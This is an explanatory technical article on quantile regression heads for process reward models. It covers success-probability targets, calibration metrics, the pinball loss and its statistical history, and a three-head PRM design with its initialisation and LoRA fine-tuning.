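# Quantile regression heads for process reward models and the weighted quantile loss

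## Process reward models and the chance of success they predict

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a solution, usually one that a language model is still writing for a mathematics problem. The score is normally between 0 and 1, and people often read it as the probability that the solution will end in the right answer, so 0.7 after the third step would mean a 70% chance. Quantile regression heads replace this single score with several estimates of the same probability, such as a low, a middle and a high one.

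An outcome reward model, the older kind, gives one score to a whole finished solution. That score can show that a solution failed without showing where, and it can be high for a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. A process reward model (PRM) can also score an unfinished solution. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists the main uses of PRMs as ranking finished solutions, steering a search through unfinished ones, and supplying rewards for further training of a language model. In an early large effort at OpenAI, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 individual steps as positive, negative or neutral. The PRM they trained on those labels picked out correct solutions more often than their outcome reward model did.

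### A problem solved in four steps

Qwen, Alibaba's language-model team, published a PRM trained on those human labels, with a worked example. In the example, neighbours put 18 pink plastic flamingos on a lawn on Friday. On Saturday they remove a third of them, paint them white and put them back. On Sunday they add another 18 pink ones. How many more pink flamingos than white ones are now on the lawn? The table gives a language model's solution and the PRM's score after each step.

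| Step | Content of the step | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 18 pink flamingos on Friday. | 0.99 |
| 2 | The neighbours repaint 6, which leaves 18 pink and 6 white. | 0.23 |
| 3 | They add 18 pink, which makes 36 pink and 6 white. | 0.68 |
| 4 | 36 − 6 = 30, so the answer is 30. | 0.94 |

The mistake is in step 2. Repainting 6 of 18 flamingos leaves 12 pink ones, and the right answer is 24. The score drops sharply at that step, then climbs back to 0.94 for the finished solution, even though its answer is wrong. That makes no sense if the score is the chance of reaching the right answer. Lightman and colleagues' labels stop at the first mistake, so the training data didn't determine what the last two scores should be.

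A prefix is a question together with any solution steps written so far, so a question with no steps yet is also a prefix. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) attaches its correctness labels to prefixes rather than single steps. Step 3 above shows why. Its arithmetic, 18 + 18 = 36, is right but uses a false count, so it is unclear whether the step on its own should be called correct. The policy model is the language model that writes the solutions. A rollout is one completion of a prefix by the policy model, through to a final answer.

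With these terms, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, define the quantity that the quantile heads are meant to predict. The success probability of a prefix is

p = Pr(the policy model reaches a correct answer | question, steps so far).

The success rate p is not directly observable, but researchers can estimate it by having the policy model complete the same prefix several times independently and comparing the final answers with the correct one. If 2 of 8 completions, or rollouts, are correct, the estimate is p̃ = 2/8 = 0.25. Park and colleagues ran 8 rollouts from every prefix in their data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had already used this kind of estimate in *Math-Shepherd* to label steps without human help.

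With eight rollouts, the estimate of p can take only nine values (0, 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1), and a second batch may well give a different one. If p is 0.25, the chance that exactly 2 of the 8 succeed is only 31%, and the chance that all 8 fail is 10%. More rollouts would make the estimate more precise, but the policy model has to write a full solution for each one, and a training set needs them for many thousands of prefixes.

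### From two logits to one score

Most PRMs are language models with a modified last layer. Developers insert a special marker after each step and read the model's output at that position. The underlying network processes text from left to right, so the score at a marker depends on the prefix alone, as Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, point out; later steps have no influence on it. The raw output is a pair of unbounded numbers called logits, one for "good" and one for "bad". The softmax function turns them into a score r:

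r = exp(good) / (exp(good) + exp(bad)).

With logits of 2.0 and 0.9, r is 0.75. Only the difference between the logits matters, so 5.0 and 3.9 give the same result. Models differ in how they produce the two logits. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small two-output network, while Li and colleagues keep that layer and use its logits for the words "Yes" and "No".

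The better reason to read a PRM's output r as a success probability is how the PRM is trained, since lying between 0 and 1 does not by itself make r a probability. Developers commonly train PRMs with cross-entropy loss, which is −p̃ log r − (1 − p̃) log(1 − r) when the target is an estimated success rate p̃. Over many batches of rollouts, p̃ averages out to the true success probability p, so the average loss is lowest at r = p. A model with enough data and capacity should therefore output a value close to p.

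This holds only if the training target was the success rate. Wang and colleagues describe both a soft label, which is the fraction of rollouts that succeed, and a hard label, which is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise. If 2 of 8 rollouts succeed, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1. A PRM that fits hard labels perfectly will output the chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds, which for a prefix with p = 0.25 is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 0.90. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used hard labels, filtered by a second language model, to train the PRM that Park and colleagues later took as their main test case. One would expect a PRM trained on such labels to overestimate success somewhat, and Park and colleagues did find overestimation.

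### "This step is correct" and "this model will succeed"

A step score can thus represent either the step's correctness or the chance of future success, and the literature calls both kinds of model PRMs. Gadetsky and colleagues note both uses and choose the first. Zhang and colleagues would reserve "PRM" for models that score correctness and call a predictor of future success a value model. The term "value" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means the reward that a given policy can expect from a given state. *AgentPRM* (2025) writes the success probability of a software agent's action as a value of this kind, with the policy included in the notation.

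Whether a prefix is correct depends only on its text. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too, so the label can change at most once. The success probability also depends on the policy model, and it can rise as well as fall. After step 2 of the flamingo problem, a capable policy model may correct the count of 18 pink and 6 white birds, which adds up to 24 when there should be 18. A weaker model carries on to the wrong answer, 30. A weak model can also make a mistake that ruins a solution whose steps so far are all correct.

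A prefix's chance of success depends heavily on the policy model that completes it. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Park and colleagues report that Llama-3.2-1B reached the right answer in 23% of its attempts from the bare question and Qwen-2.5-7B in 80%. These percentages are the average success probabilities of the same 500 prefixes under the two models. An ordinary PRM takes only the text as input, so it has to give each prefix the same score for both models.

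Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, treat this dependence as a defect because they hold that the correctness of a step should not change with the model that continues it. They compared hard labels from rollouts with human step labels, and the two agreed on 61% to 66.5% of steps across seven policy models. That is a lot of noise for someone who wants to find errors in a proof. But someone deciding how many more solutions to request from a particular model needs to predict how that model will do, and a PRM without the dependence would be of little help.

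The meaning chosen for the score also affects results. Zhang and colleagues trained one PRM on 860,000 samples with rollout labels and another on 264,000 with human labels. The human-labelled PRM was much better at locating the first wrong step, with an average F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions) of 56.5 against 40.1. When each PRM picked one solution out of eight, the rollout-labelled PRM's pick had the right final answer slightly more often, 65.9% of the time against 64.9%. The difference is small, but it is consistent with the labelling, because rollout labels reward whatever leads to right answers and the second test measures only whether the final answer is right.

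### Ranking solutions and setting budgets

In best-of-N, the policy model writes N complete solutions, the PRM scores each, and the program returns the one with the highest score. The step scores must therefore be reduced to one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives 0.15 for the flamingo solution. Wang and colleagues take the lowest, 0.23. Taking the last would give 0.94. Zhang and colleagues argue that the last score is the right choice for a PRM trained on rollouts, because an estimate of future success at the final step already accounts for the earlier steps, and multiplying such estimates would count the same uncertainty repeatedly. In their tests, the last score worked best for PRMs of that kind, while the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on judgements of correctness.

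Beam search applies the PRM earlier, while solutions are still unfinished. It keeps K partial solutions, has the policy model write M possible next steps for each, scores all K × M extended prefixes and keeps the K best. With K = 8 and M = 8, it scores 64 candidates per round and discards 56. The cycle repeats until the remaining solutions are complete.

Both methods depend only on the order of the scores. If three candidates score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the first is selected, as it would be if the PRM had scored them 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30. A PRM can therefore double every success probability and still rank the candidates well.

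The size of a PRM's score matters when a program uses it to decide how many solutions to request before the policy model has written anything. If p, the chance that a single solution is correct, is 0.5, four solutions contain at least one correct one with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, about 94%. If p is 0.05, that probability is only 19%, and reaching 94% takes about 55 solutions. A PRM that outputs 0.5 when the true value is 0.05 would therefore lead the program to stop after four solutions, usually without a correct one. The direction of the error also matters, because underestimating p wastes computation, while overestimating it can leave the program without a correct solution.

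### Measuring whether the size is right

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Two measures of miscalibration are common in this field, and lower is better for both.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome. In weather forecasting, the outcome is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. Park and colleagues replace this outcome with the estimated success rate p̃. If a PRM outputs 0.70 for a prefix with p̃ = 0.25 and 0.40 for one with p̃ = 0.50, the squared differences are 0.2025 and 0.01, and the Brier score is their average, about 0.106. Even a PRM that outputs the true success probability p usually scores above zero, because p̃ is a noisy estimate of p. With p = 0.25 and 8 rollouts, its expected Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75 / 8, or about 0.023.

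To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), predictions are grouped into bins by size. The ECE is the average gap between each bin's mean prediction and mean outcome, weighted by the bin's share of the data. Suppose 6 of 10 predictions fall in a high bin, where the mean prediction is 0.85 and the mean success rate is 0.55. The other 4 fall in a low bin, where the means are 0.20 and 0.15. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20.

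Park and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have a low ECE even if its predictions are uninformative. Suppose half of all prefixes have a success rate of 0.9 and half have 0.1. A model that outputs 0.5 for every prefix puts all its predictions in one bin, where the average outcome is also 0.5, so its ECE is zero. These predictions are useless for setting budgets. The model's Brier score of 0.16 reflects the error, so it helps to read the two measures together.

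### Quantiles

Calibration on average still leaves individual prefixes with the wrong number. Imagine ten prefixes that are so alike, as far as a PRM can tell, that it gives them all the same score, although their true success probabilities are

0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.50, 0.60, 0.75, 0.85, 0.90.

Their mean is 0.45. A PRM that outputs 0.45 for all ten is perfectly calibrated on this group, but it overestimates five of them, one by a factor of nine.

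The quantile at level τ (the Greek letter tau) of such a list is the value with a fraction τ of the numbers at or below it. For these ten numbers, the quantile is 0.05 at τ = 0.1, because one number in ten is at or below 0.05, and 0.85 at τ = 0.9. At τ = 0.5 it is 0.35, which is called the median. Many textbooks instead place the median of a list with an even number of entries halfway between the middle two, here at 0.425. A program that assumes a 0.05 chance of success will request enough solutions for all ten prefixes and more than it needs for nine of them. Getting a PRM to output this low quantile instead of the mean requires a training loss that penalizes overestimates more than underestimates.

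## The pinball loss and Koenker and Bassett's quantile regression

Regression fits a formula that predicts one quantity from others. The standard method, least squares, picks the formula with the smallest sum of squared errors. Its prediction for a given input estimates the conditional mean, the average outcome among all cases with that input. Averages can hide important differences. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, gives the example of smaller school classes, which may help the good students and do nothing for the weaker ones, or the reverse.

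The economists Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett wanted formulas for the median and other quantiles too. An ordinary quantile is the solution to a simple minimization problem, and their 1978 paper, *Regression Quantiles*, showed that this problem extends to formulas with inputs. They were also concerned about errors that do not follow the bell curve. Estimators built from their regression quantiles are about as precise as least squares when errors follow the bell curve, and much more precise for many other error distributions.

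Median regression, which minimizes the sum of absolute errors, long predates Koenker and Bassett's work. Boscovich used it to fit lines in the 18th century, with the added condition that the errors average zero. Edgeworth dropped that condition in 1888. Koenker knows of nobody before the mid-1970s who thought regression for other quantiles might be interesting.

*Quantile Regression* (Koenker and Hallock, 2001), a survey for economists, uses household food spending as one example. According to statsmodels' *Engel (1857) food expenditure data*, the data give the annual income and food spending, in Belgian francs, of 235 working-class Belgian households in 1857. Straight lines fitted to these data give the following predictions of food spending.

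| Fitted line | Income of 1,000 francs | Income of 2,000 francs |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile at τ = 0.05 | 468 | 812 |
| Median (τ = 0.5) | 642 | 1,202 |
| Quantile at τ = 0.95 | 773 | 1,482 |
| Least squares | 633 | 1,118 |

The gap between the lowest and highest quantile lines grows from 305 to 670 francs. Food spending varies more among richer households, which the least-squares line alone does not show.

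### The loss and its lowest point

The pinball loss for a prediction r, an outcome y and a quantile level τ between 0 and 1 is

τ · max(0, y − r) + (1 − τ) · max(0, r − y).

Only one of the two terms can be above zero at a time. The loss is τ for a prediction one unit too low and 1 − τ for a prediction one unit too high. At τ = 0.9, an underestimate therefore has nine times the loss of an overestimate of the same size, and at τ = 0.1 the reverse is true. At τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error.

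Suppose a single number r has to serve as the prediction for every outcome. Write F(r) for the share of outcomes at or below r, and raise r by a tiny amount d. For the share 1 − F(r) of outcomes above r, the underestimate shrinks by d, which saves τd each. For the share F(r) at or below r, the overestimate grows by d, which costs (1 − τ)d each. Per unit of d, the expected loss changes by

(1 − τ) · F(r) − τ · (1 − F(r)) = F(r) − τ.

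This slope is negative while less than a share τ of the outcomes lies at or below r, so raising the prediction reduces the expected loss, and positive once more than τ lies there, so raising it increases the loss. The expected loss is therefore lowest where F(r) = τ, which is the quantile at level τ. Because F never falls as r rises, the loss has no other local minimum where training could get stuck. Koenker reaches the same condition by differentiating the expected loss, and traces the idea back at least to Edgeworth.

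For a finite list of numbers, the total loss can be flat at its minimum. This happens with the earlier list of ten success probabilities from 0.05 to 0.90 when τ = 0.1. If the prediction r is between 0.05 and 0.10, exactly a tenth of the list lies at or below r, so the slope is zero and the total loss stays at 0.40. By convention, the quantile is the smallest value that minimizes the loss, here 0.05. Predicting the mean, 0.45, gives a total loss of 1.35.

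### Five outcomes at τ = 0.9

Let the outcomes be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with a mean of 4. The table shows the total underestimation and overestimation for several constant predictions. Each unit of underestimation adds 0.9 to the loss, and each unit of overestimation adds 0.1.

| Prediction | Total underestimation | Total overestimation | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the median) | 8 | 3 | 7.5 |
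| 4 (the mean) | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 18 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 3.0 |
| 11 | 0 | 35 | 3.5 |

Errors above and below the mean always balance, and here each side adds up to 6. But the mean gives a high loss when underestimates are weighted nine times as heavily as overestimates. Between 4 and 10, raising the prediction by one unit reduces the loss by 0.9 for the one outcome above it and increases it by 0.1 for each of the four below, a net reduction of 0.5. Beyond 10, all five outcomes are below the prediction and each further unit adds 0.5, so the loss is lowest at 10.

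The best prediction is therefore 10, although four of the five outcomes are 4 or less. This is a poor guess at a typical outcome, but it suits someone who needs a number that outcomes rarely exceed. For the same five outcomes, the best prediction is 3 at τ = 0.5 and 1 at τ = 0.1.

### From a constant to a function of the input

Sorting the outcomes gives a quantile when there are no inputs. Once income is an input, few households share exactly the same income, so there are too few outcomes at each income to sort. Minimizing the pinball loss still works, even with only one outcome per household. Koenker and Bassett replace the constant r with a formula, here a + b · income, and choose the a and b that minimize the total pinball loss over all households.

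A fraction of the outcomes close to τ lies below the fitted line. Koenker explains that if the line has p coefficients and N of the n outcomes lie strictly below it, then τ is between N/n and (N + p)/n, provided no more than p points fall exactly on one line. With 235 households, two coefficients and τ = 0.9, either 210 or 211 households must lie below the line.

A straight line can have the right share of households below it across the whole sample and still lie too high for poor households and too low for rich ones. To be right at every income, the formula must be flexible enough to follow the true quantile wherever it bends. If it can take any value at each input, the argument for a constant applies to each input separately, and the best value there is the quantile of the outcomes that occur with that input. Steinwart and Christmann (2011), in *Estimating conditional quantiles with the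 help of the pinball loss*, state the general result that when the conditional quantile is unique, it is the only function that minimizes the expected loss, apart from differences on a set of inputs with probability zero.

In practice this requires a flexible enough function and enough data. A model with too few parameters can only approximate the conditional quantile. Training minimizes the average loss on a finite sample, and the function that minimizes it may not minimize the expected loss.

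A prediction can also have nearly the lowest possible loss without being close to the quantile. Suppose the outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the quantile at τ = 0.1 is 0.1. Predicting 0.1 gives an expected loss of 0.045, while predicting twice that value, 0.2, gives 0.050. If few outcomes lie near the quantile, the loss curve is even flatter around its minimum, which gives training an even weaker signal for finding the quantile.

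Steinwart and Christmann prove bounds on this kind of error. If the density of outcomes stays above some positive level, the error in the predicted quantile is at most a constant times the square root of the excess loss. If the quantile itself has positive probability, the bound shrinks faster, in proportion to the excess loss. If outcomes become sparse towards the quantile, the bound shrinks more slowly than the square root. The theory assumes that outcomes are bounded, as success rates are. The rates of learning they derive from it are for support vector machines, so they can't be used to work out how many examples a neural network needs.

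Fitting each level separately can also produce inconsistent answers, with a predicted 0.9-quantile below the predicted median for some inputs.

### Outliers and linear programming

If the largest of the five outcomes changes from 10 to 100, the mean jumps from 4 to 22, while the median stays at 3 and the 0.1-quantile at 1. As Koenker points out, outcomes above and below the median can move freely without affecting it, as long as none crosses it. This is because the slope F(r) − τ depends on how many outcomes lie on each side of the prediction, not on how far away they are. In gradient descent, an outcome above the prediction pushes it up with strength τ, whether the outcome is one unit away or a thousand. Under squared error, the push grows with the distance.

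Quantiles at extreme levels are less protected from outliers in small samples. The 0.9-quantile of five numbers is the largest of them, so if one is an outlier of 100, the quantile is also 100. With a thousand outcomes, changing one can shift the 0.9-quantile no further than a neighbouring value in the sorted list.

In the Belgian data, the richest household spent much less on food than the median line predicts. Its large error pulls the least-squares line down at high incomes, which partly explains why the least-squares line is flatter than the median line.

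A distribution has quantiles even when its tails are so heavy that its mean is infinite. The expected pinball loss can then be infinite too, which makes it useless for comparing predictions. *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs* (2026) therefore subtracts the loss of predicting zero for the same outcome. The subtracted amount is the same for every prediction, so the best prediction does not change, and the expected difference stays finite.

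For straight-line formulas, a computer can find the exact minimum. Give each household i two non-negative numbers, u for how far the line falls short of its spending and v for how far the line exceeds it. The task is then to minimize the sum of τ · uᵢ + (1 − τ) · vᵢ, subject to

spendingᵢ = a + b · incomeᵢ + uᵢ − vᵢ.

The sum and the constraints are linear in the unknowns, so the problem is a linear program, which standard methods can solve quickly. Edgeworth's proposal for median regression attracted little interest until researchers recognized it as a linear program in the 1950s. A neural network's output is not linear in its weights, so developers train networks with gradient descent on the same loss.

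### Why squared error and cross-entropy lead to the mean

The expected squared error of a constant prediction r has the slope 2(r − m), where m is the mean outcome. It is zero only at r = m. For cross-entropy with targets between 0 and 1, the slope is

(r − m) / (r(1 − r)),

which is also zero only at r = m. Neither slope contains anything like the level τ that a developer could adjust to aim higher or lower.

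For outcomes that are either 0 or 1, the mean is the probability of a 1, written η. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) rewrites the expected squared error of a prediction r as η(1 − η) + (r − η)². The first term does not depend on r, and the second is zero only when r equals η. Minimizing squared error therefore gives the probability, which is what one wants from a classifier. But when prefixes look alike and differ in their success probability, minimizing squared error gives only the average of those probabilities, which is why Park and colleagues change the loss.

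Weighting squared underestimates and overestimates differently gives a prediction called an expectile, which depends on how far away the outcomes are. For the outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with weights of 0.9 on squared underestimates and 0.1 on squared overestimates, the expectile is about 7.7, above the mean of 4. If the 10 becomes 100, the expectile rises to 70. Unlike a quantile, an expectile does not have a fixed share of outcomes below it.

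*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) describes which losses suit means and which suit quantiles. A theorem by Savage shows that, under mild conditions, only the Bregman functions make the mean the best prediction in all cases. This family of losses includes squared error and, for yes-or-no events, cross-entropy. A corresponding theorem by Thomson and Saerens shows that the only suitable losses for quantiles are the pinball loss and versions of it that first apply the same non-decreasing transformation to the prediction and the outcome.

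A simulation by Gneiting shows what can go wrong when the loss does not match the target. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset price 100,000 times. A statistician knows the process that generates the prices and always gives the true conditional mean. An optimist always predicts 5, and a pessimist always predicts 0.05. The statistician has the lowest squared error, 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61. But the pessimist, who uses no information, has the lowest absolute error, 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97.

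The prices in this simulation are strongly skewed, and the forecast that minimizes expected absolute error is the median, which is only 0.455 times the mean. When the statistician switches to forecasting the median, the absolute error falls to 0.86, well below the pessimist's. The earlier forecasts of the mean were correct, but absolute error is the wrong score for judging them. Comparing a PRM trained to predict a low quantile with an ordinary PRM by mean squared error has the same problem, because the quantile model could predict its quantile correctly and still look worse.

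### A score for the whole distribution

Predictions at many levels together describe a whole distribution, and their average pinball loss approximates an established score for one. Let F(z) now be the probability that a forecast gives to outcomes at or below z, and Q(τ) the forecast's quantile at level τ. If the outcome turns out to be y, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz,

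where 1{z ≥ y} is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. At each threshold z, the forecast gives a probability for the event that the outcome is at most z, and the squared difference is the Brier score for that event. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) accordingly describes the CRPS as the integral of Brier scores over all thresholds.

The CRPS also equals twice the integral of the pinball loss over all levels:

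CRPS = 2 ∫₀¹ [τ · max(0, y − Q(τ)) + (1 − τ) · max(0, Q(τ) − y)] dτ.

*Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Implicit Quantile Networks* (2021) credits this form to Laio and Tamea. To see why it holds, take a threshold z above the outcome y. For every level τ greater than F(z), z lies between y and the forecast quantile Q(τ), which is too high, and each unit of the excess adds 2(1 − τ) to the integral. Integrating over τ from F(z) to 1 gives (1 − F(z))², which is the integrand of the CRPS at z. If z is below y, it lies between Q(τ) and y for every level up to F(z). The forecast quantile is too low at those levels, and integrating 2τ over them gives F(z)², which is the CRPS integrand for z below y.

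With a limited number of levels, an average replaces the integral. For a forecast that spreads its probability evenly from 0 to 1 and an outcome of 0.5, the exact CRPS is 0.083. Twice the average pinball loss is 0.084 over the 99 levels 0.01 to 0.99, 0.089 over the nine levels 0.1 to 0.9, and 0.053 over only the levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) uses this kind of approximation to score weather forecasts that consist of quantiles.

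Three levels are thus too few to measure the quality of a whole distribution well. They can still be good training targets, because the loss at each level has its minimum at the right quantile whatever other levels the average includes. But the average loss does not measure the shape of the distribution between the three levels.

### Two uses of "weighted quantile loss"

Park and colleagues train their PRM with a weighted quantile loss (wQL), which is the pinball loss averaged over several quantile levels. "Weighted" refers to the factors τ and 1 − τ, which set the penalty for errors in each direction. Every level counts equally in the average.

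In forecasting, "weighted quantile loss" usually means a pinball loss divided by the size of the outcomes. *AutoGluon-TimeSeries* (2023), which describes a forecasting toolkit, doubles the summed pinball loss at each level, divides it by the sum of the absolute outcomes, and averages the results over the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. *Chronos* (2024), on a family of forecasting models, reports a weighted quantile loss at the same nine levels. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) also divides by the size of the outcomes but leaves out the doubling. Its data come from four simulators with very different scales, so without the division the targets with the largest numbers would dominate the loss.

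Published figures under this name are therefore not directly comparable. For the outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, a constant prediction of 10 at τ = 0.9 has a total pinball loss of 3.0, or an average of 0.6 per outcome. Dividing the total by the sum of the outcomes, 20, gives 0.15, and the doubled version gives 0.30.

Dividing the loss by one fixed total for the whole dataset does not change the best prediction. If each outcome's loss is instead divided by that outcome, small outcomes get more weight, and Gneiting shows that the best prediction becomes the quantile of a reweighted distribution. In the example with five outcomes, this lowers the best prediction at τ = 0.5 from 3 to 2. Success rates already lie between 0 and 1, so there is little reason to divide at all. Dividing by the outcome would also be impossible for a prefix from which every rollout failed, because its estimated success rate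 is zero.

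## A process reward model with three quantile heads

In June 2025, Park and colleagues published a method for turning an ordinary PRM into one that predicts quantiles, and they presented it at NeurIPS later that year. The modified PRM has three quantile heads, for the levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and is trained on success rates measured with rollouts. Earlier work had given neural networks quantile outputs for video games and chatbots, but those quantiles described different quantities.

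### Earlier networks with quantile outputs

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The return of an action is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less. DQN, a program that plays Atari video games, uses a neural network with one output per action, which estimates that action's average return. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) gave the network 200 outputs per action and called the result QR-DQN. These outputs estimate quantiles of the action's return at evenly spaced levels from 0.0025 to 0.9975.

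These quantiles describe randomness in the returns. If an action brings 0 points half the time and 100 points otherwise, the average return is 50, but the quantiles are 0 at every level up to 0.5 and 100 above it. Dabney and colleagues distinguish this randomness from error in the network's estimates. More training would not remove it. QR-DQN still chose the action with the highest mean return, yet its median score over 57 games was 211% of the human baseline, against 79% for DQN. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) still ranked it first among Atari programs that did not combine several improvements.

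Park and colleagues use the plain pinball loss. The best version of QR-DQN used a smoothed pinball loss, which is quadratic for errors smaller than 1. The smoothed loss would be a poor choice for success rates because they lie between 0 and 1, so every error would fall in the quadratic part and the outputs would be expectiles instead of quantiles.

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) applied quantile regression to reward models that score a chatbot's response by how good people would find it. The training data contain ratings of responses on 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, honesty and the readability of code. For each attribute, Dorka fitted 19 linear formulas, one for each quantile level from 0.05 to 0.95, that predict the rating's quantiles from the output of a language model whose weights stayed fixed. A small network then computes from the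 user's prompt how much each attribute should count, and uses this to average the attributes' quantiles at each level.

Here the quantiles describe the spread of ratings. Dorka's motivation is that if some people find a response excellent and others find it inappropriate, a single score lands in the middle, while a low and a high quantile can represent both opinions. But not all the ratings came from people. The language model GPT-4 supplied the scores in *UltraFeedback* (2023), the largest of the eight datasets. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, Dorka's model scored 91.2, slightly above the 90.8 of a similar model with one estimate per attribute.

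Predicting quantiles of the return, as QR-DQN does, would be of little use for mathematics problems, where a solution is either right (1) or wrong (0). If the probability p of a right solution is 0.25, the outcome is 0 three times out of four, so its quantiles at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are 0, 0 and 1. Every p above 0.1 and up to 0.5 gives the same three quantiles.

Park and colleagues therefore predict quantiles of p itself. For a given prefix and policy model, p is one fixed number, and the spread comes from the PRM's uncertainty about it. They attribute this uncertainty to limited training data and model capacity, which leave the PRM unable to distinguish some prefixes with very different success probabilities. Unlike the randomness in an Atari game, this uncertainty can shrink with more data or a better model. Noise in the measured success rates also adds some spread.

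### 500 questions and many thousands of prefixes

The training questions come from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Park and colleagues drew 500 at random from its training part, so these are different problems from the 500 in MATH500, which they used for testing. The data collection then has three steps:

1. The policy model writes 8 separate solutions to each question.
2. A program cuts each solution after every step, which gives one prefix per step.
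3. The policy model completes each prefix 8 times, and the share of correct final answers is the estimated success rate p̃.

The policy model samples words at random, at the common temperature of 0.7, so the 8 completions of a prefix usually differ. Each training example consists of a question, a prefix and the prefix's p̃.

Sampling 8 solutions for each of the 500 questions gives 4,000 solutions, and Park and colleagues mention that a typical solution has 20 steps or more. At 20 steps each, that makes 80,000 prefixes, and 8 completions per prefix makes 640,000 completions for one policy model. The examples are less varied than their number suggests, since each question supplies about 160 of them. Two prefixes that differ only in their last step will usually have similar success probabilities, and the examples include no types of problem that are absent from the 500 questions.

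The sampling covers the policy model's own mistakes, because some of the 8 solutions go wrong and their later prefixes contain the error. The data therefore include prefixes from which the policy model seldom recovers, as well as ones from which it nearly always succeeds. Once a prefix includes the final answer, its completions can rarely change the outcome, so p̃ should nearly always be 0 or 1.

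The fine-tuned PRM can predict a policy model's success only if that model wrote both the solutions and the completions. On their project page, Park and colleagues attribute much of the overestimation in existing PRMs to a mismatch between the model that generated the training data and the model being scored. Developers often train a PRM on solutions from a strong model, such as one with 72 billion parameters, and users then apply it to a model with 1 billion. The PRM's scores reflect the strong model's ability to complete a partial solution, which the weak model lacks.

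The remedy is to collect new data for each policy model and fine-tune a separate PRM on it. Park and colleagues tested six policy models, and the fine-tuned PRMs gave them different sample budgets for the same 500 questions, which one shared PRM could not have done. The method takes more compute than it first appears, because each new policy model requires running hundreds of thousands of completions again.

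### Three outputs in place of two logits

At the marker after each step, the network produces a list of several thousand numbers called the hidden state, h. The last layer of an ordinary PRM turns h into two logits, each with its own list of weights w and a constant b:

good = w_good · h + b_good

bad = w_bad · h + b_bad

The dot means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding the results. The softmax function then combines the two logits into one score.

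Park and colleagues replace this layer with one that has an output for each of the levels τ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9:

r_τ = σ(w_τ · h + b_τ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A softmax over three outputs would force them to add up to 1, which makes sense for competing categories but not for three estimates of the same quantity. With separate sigmoids, the outputs can be 0.10, 0.40 and 0.80.

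If the heads are accurate, p should lie between the 0.1 and 0.9 predictions for about 80% of prefixes. The 0.5 head replaces the old single score in the calibration tests, and the 0.1 head is later used to set the number of samples. All three heads use the same hidden state, so the additional outputs add almost no computation.

### Why every head starts at the old score

A new layer with random weights would throw away what the PRM had already learned about reading its own hidden state. Park and colleagues instead give each of the three heads the same starting weights, the difference between the old "good" and "bad" weights:

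w_τ = w_good − w_bad and b_τ = b_good − b_bad.

With these weights, each head initially reproduces the old score exactly. To see this, divide the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(good):

exp(good) / (exp(good) + exp(bad)) = 1 / (1 + exp(bad − good)) = σ(good − bad).

The old score is therefore the sigmoid of the difference between the logits. That difference is

good − bad = (w_good − w_bad) · h + (b_good − b_bad),

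which is what each new head computes before its sigmoid. With logits of 2.0 and 0.9, the difference is 1.1, and σ(1.1) = 0.75. All three heads start at 0.75, the same value the softmax gave.

Any gap that later opens between the heads comes from training.

### Fine-tuning a small part of the network

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a trained network's weights unchanged and adds a correction to some of its weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two much smaller matrices, and training adjusts only those. The rank is the dimension the two small matrices share. For example, a 4,000 × 4,000 weight matrix has 16 million entries, while a rank-2 correction is the product of a 4,000 × 2 matrix and a 2 × 4,000 matrix, which have 16,000 entries in total.

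Park and colleagues use rank-2 corrections and apply them only to the query and value matrices in every fourth layer. These matrices are part of the attention mechanism, through which a language model draws on earlier text. The query matrix affects how much each earlier word counts at the current position, and the value matrix affects what information those words contribute. A 28-layer network therefore has 14 corrected matrices. A scaling parameter of 32 sets the strength of the corrections, and dropout randomly zeroes a tenth of their inputs during training to help prevent overfitting. LoRA normally starts with one of the two small matrices in each correction at zero, so the corrections have no effect at first and the heads begin at the old score.

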